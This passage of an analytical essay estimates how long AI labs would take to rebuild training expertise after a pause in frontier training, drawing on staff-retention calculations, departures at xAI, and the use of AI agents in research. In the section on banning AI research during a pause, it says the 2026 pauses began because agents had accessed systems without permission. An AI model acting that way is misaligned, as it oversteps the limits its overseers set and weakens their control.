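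Losing one skill would not be a disaster either. If three people held each skill and the rate were 0.6, the company would lose about two of the 20 skills in a year on average, and it might relearn them by trial and error.

Rehiring greatly improves the odds. If each person who left has a one-in-three chance of coming back, the chance of having all 20 skills after a year rises from 15% to 58% with three holders of each skill, and from 69% to 95% with five. The company only needs to bring back one former holder of each missing skill, which might mean calling just two people.

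A company trying to reassemble a training team would have difficulty knowing whom to call. Like the laser builders in Collins's study, it might not know which skills mattered until a training run failed. It would be sensible to keep in touch with all the team's former members, including those whose jobs seemed unimportant.

### When people leave together

The calculation assumes that people leave independently of one another. In practice, people with the same skill often work together, have the same manager and get calls from the same recruiters. If the three holders of each skill always stayed or left as a group, having three would be no safer than having one, and the company would lose an average of nine skills in a year instead of two.

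Tony Wu, who led xAI's reasoning team, announced his departure on 10 February 2026, and another co-founder, Jimmy Ba, resigned within 24 hours. The Next Web (2026) reports that all 11 of Musk's co-founders had left by 28 March. SpaceX had bought xAI at the start of February, so the departures probably had a common cause, as departures during a pause would.

xAI nevertheless did very well in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which gives its best model an Arena rating of 1,495 in March, second only to Anthropic's 1,503. A gap of eight points means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 51% of the time. This doesn't show that the departures were harmless, because the company had trained that model before most of them. Musk himself acknowledged that Grok lagged behind its main competitors, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*,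 which also reports that it trailed badly in coding.

A group that leaves together for one employer may be easier to rehire than the same number of people scattered across ten companies. Its members keep working together, so hiring them back could restore several skills and an established team at once. Their new employer would try to prevent this.

### What do code and trained models preserve?

Code is a much better record than the written sources that were not enough for Collins's laser builders. Anyone with the right computers can copy code exactly and run it again, whereas two laboratories can make different electrodes from the same diagram. A company could also keep the settings and measurements from earlier runs, including failed ones, to help new engineers recognise when a run is going wrong.

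But code usually shows only what engineers decided, not why. A setting may look arbitrary because the person who chose it never wrote down which alternatives had failed. An engineer also has to judge whether an odd measurement is harmless or a reason to stop a run that has already cost millions of dollars, a skill she learns mostly by watching other runs.

Trained models preserve the finished result of the work, which earlier fields could not store. A company could continue training an old model instead of starting again, or use its answers to train a new one. Other people's models can also help. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch but used data from existing open models in the final phase.

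All of this loses value as hardware and methods change. After five years the chips might be different enough that engineers would have to rewrite much of the code, and some of the people who understood the original would have left. Meta decided to rebuild its pretraining only months after releasing Llama 4, even though it still had the code, records and models. Good records would therefore help most after a pause of a year or two.

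### Can AI systems replace the missing people?

Frontier developers now use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones. If those models could do the work of departing engineers, dispersal would matter less. The companies' figures on this use look dramatic, but nearly all are self-reported.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026. By September the figure was over 90%, according to Rai. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) gives a broader measure of Claude's part in building the company's next models, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, AI agents at the company worked 3.1 days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation.

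The most relevant evidence comes from troubleshooting, where engineers traditionally relied on colleagues who had seen a problem before. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their problems to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours. The company thinks this would normally have taken two to three days. An agent with access to the code and logs can evidently replace some of the knowledge that used to leave with an experienced engineer.

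There are good reasons to doubt that AI agents can replace most of a research team's work. More than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI doesn't expect overall research progress to keep pace with its measures of activity. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person.

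Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools. Those tools are now badly out of date, so the trial is better evidence about self-assessment than about today's models. METR (2026) raised the same problem when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the risk from automated AI research.

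Even a real gain on most tasks gives a smaller gain overall. If AI systems do 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the other 20% at the old speed:

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6*

Even if the 80% took no time, the remaining 20% would limit the speed-up to fivefold. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company that lost the people who did the remaining 20% would be stuck, however quickly its agents wrote code.

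It is also unclear how well agents handle the largest training runs. In one Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best achievable, while two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Judging whether something will work at full scale is one of the skills a paused team would be most likely to lose.

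Automation may also leave fewer people with each skill. The share of Anthropic's technical hires who were junior fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Technical hiring still rose overall because the company was growing so quickly. One employee regretted that people now take small problems to Claude instead of to each other. A company could therefore come to depend on a few senior engineers whose juniors never learned the work. In the retention model, that would be like going from five people with a skill to three.

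### If the pause forbids using AI for research

The companies could use existing models during a pause that only banned training new ones. Agents could maintain the training code, test it on small models and help to teach new staff. A company can also store a model for years, so it would still have this help after its engineers had left.

A government might still forbid this. If agents kept improving training methods during the pause, developers could restart from a much stronger position than the government intended. The 2026 pauses also began because agents had accessed systems without permission. A regulator who stopped training for that reason probably would not want the same agents to run the restart unsupervised.

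Under such a ban, companies would find out how much their staff could still do without agents. OpenAI's research organisation would nominally lose about three quarters of its working hours, but a far smaller share of its useful output, because so much agent work needs correction. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Experienced programmers would probably recover quickly, and a year of working without agents might even keep their skills fresher. People who had joined the field after agents took over most of the coding would have more to learn.

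The ban would slow regrouping most if it continued after training resumed. If it ended at the same time, the old models would be available again on the first day, although someone would have to update them for changes in the code and hardware.

### How long might regrouping take?

The table gives rough estimates of how long it would take a team, after a pause ends, to be able to carry out a training run at its former level. The estimates are inferred from the build times, the retention model and the earlier halts, and no frontier developer has yet had to test the longer ones.

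| Length of pause | Conditions | Time to regroup |
|---|---|---|
| Several weeks | Full pay and plenty of related work | Days to a few weeks |
| One year | All developers pause; full pay; smaller training runs allowed | Two to six months |
| One year | One company pauses alone and loses about half its training staff | Six to 18 months |
| Five years or more | All developers pause; smaller training runs allowed | One to three years |
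| Five years or more | The pause also stops most research on training methods | Several years, with great uncertainty |

The estimate for a pause of weeks is the best supported. OpenAI resumed training after both of its 2026 pauses, with no sign that staff had left because of them. Its researchers also stayed in practice. After the company restricted work on Astra in August, computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week in the RL work it analysed, but greater use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers would have less room to switch models under a rule that covered every frontier model.

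After a year-long pause by all developers, most of the training staff would probably still be employed, and the main delay would be technical. Staff would have to check the code on whatever chips the company now had and do medium-sized runs before risking a large one. A company that had rented out its chips or dismantled its largest clusters would need longer. After the American nuclear testing halt, a lack of ships and bases delayed the Pacific tests far more than a lack of scientists did.

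A company that paused alone for a year would find it harder to regroup, because its rivals would move ahead while it rebuilt its team. Its own code and remaining staff might let it regroup faster than Thinking Machines produced Inkling, but it would then need more time to catch up. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory would simply change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company could catch up sooner by hiring from its rivals, as Meta did, if it could still afford to.

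At the lower departure rate in the model, fewer than half of a team's researchers would remain after five years, and none of them would have done a full-sized training run in that time. The new teams of 2023 to 2026 took 16 to 23 months to get close to the leaders, and their recruits had been doing similar work recently, so an estimate of one to three years to regroup may be optimistic. But a restarted team would only have to reach the level of five years earlier, and it would have better chips and perhaps the old models to help.

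After a worldwide pause, no rival would be ahead, but developers might still try to go beyond their former level. At the rate of improvement Belrose cites, the same budget would pay for four times as much computing power after five years. Companies would then have a strong incentive to start with larger training runs than anyone had done before, even though their teams would still be relearning how to manage runs of the old size.
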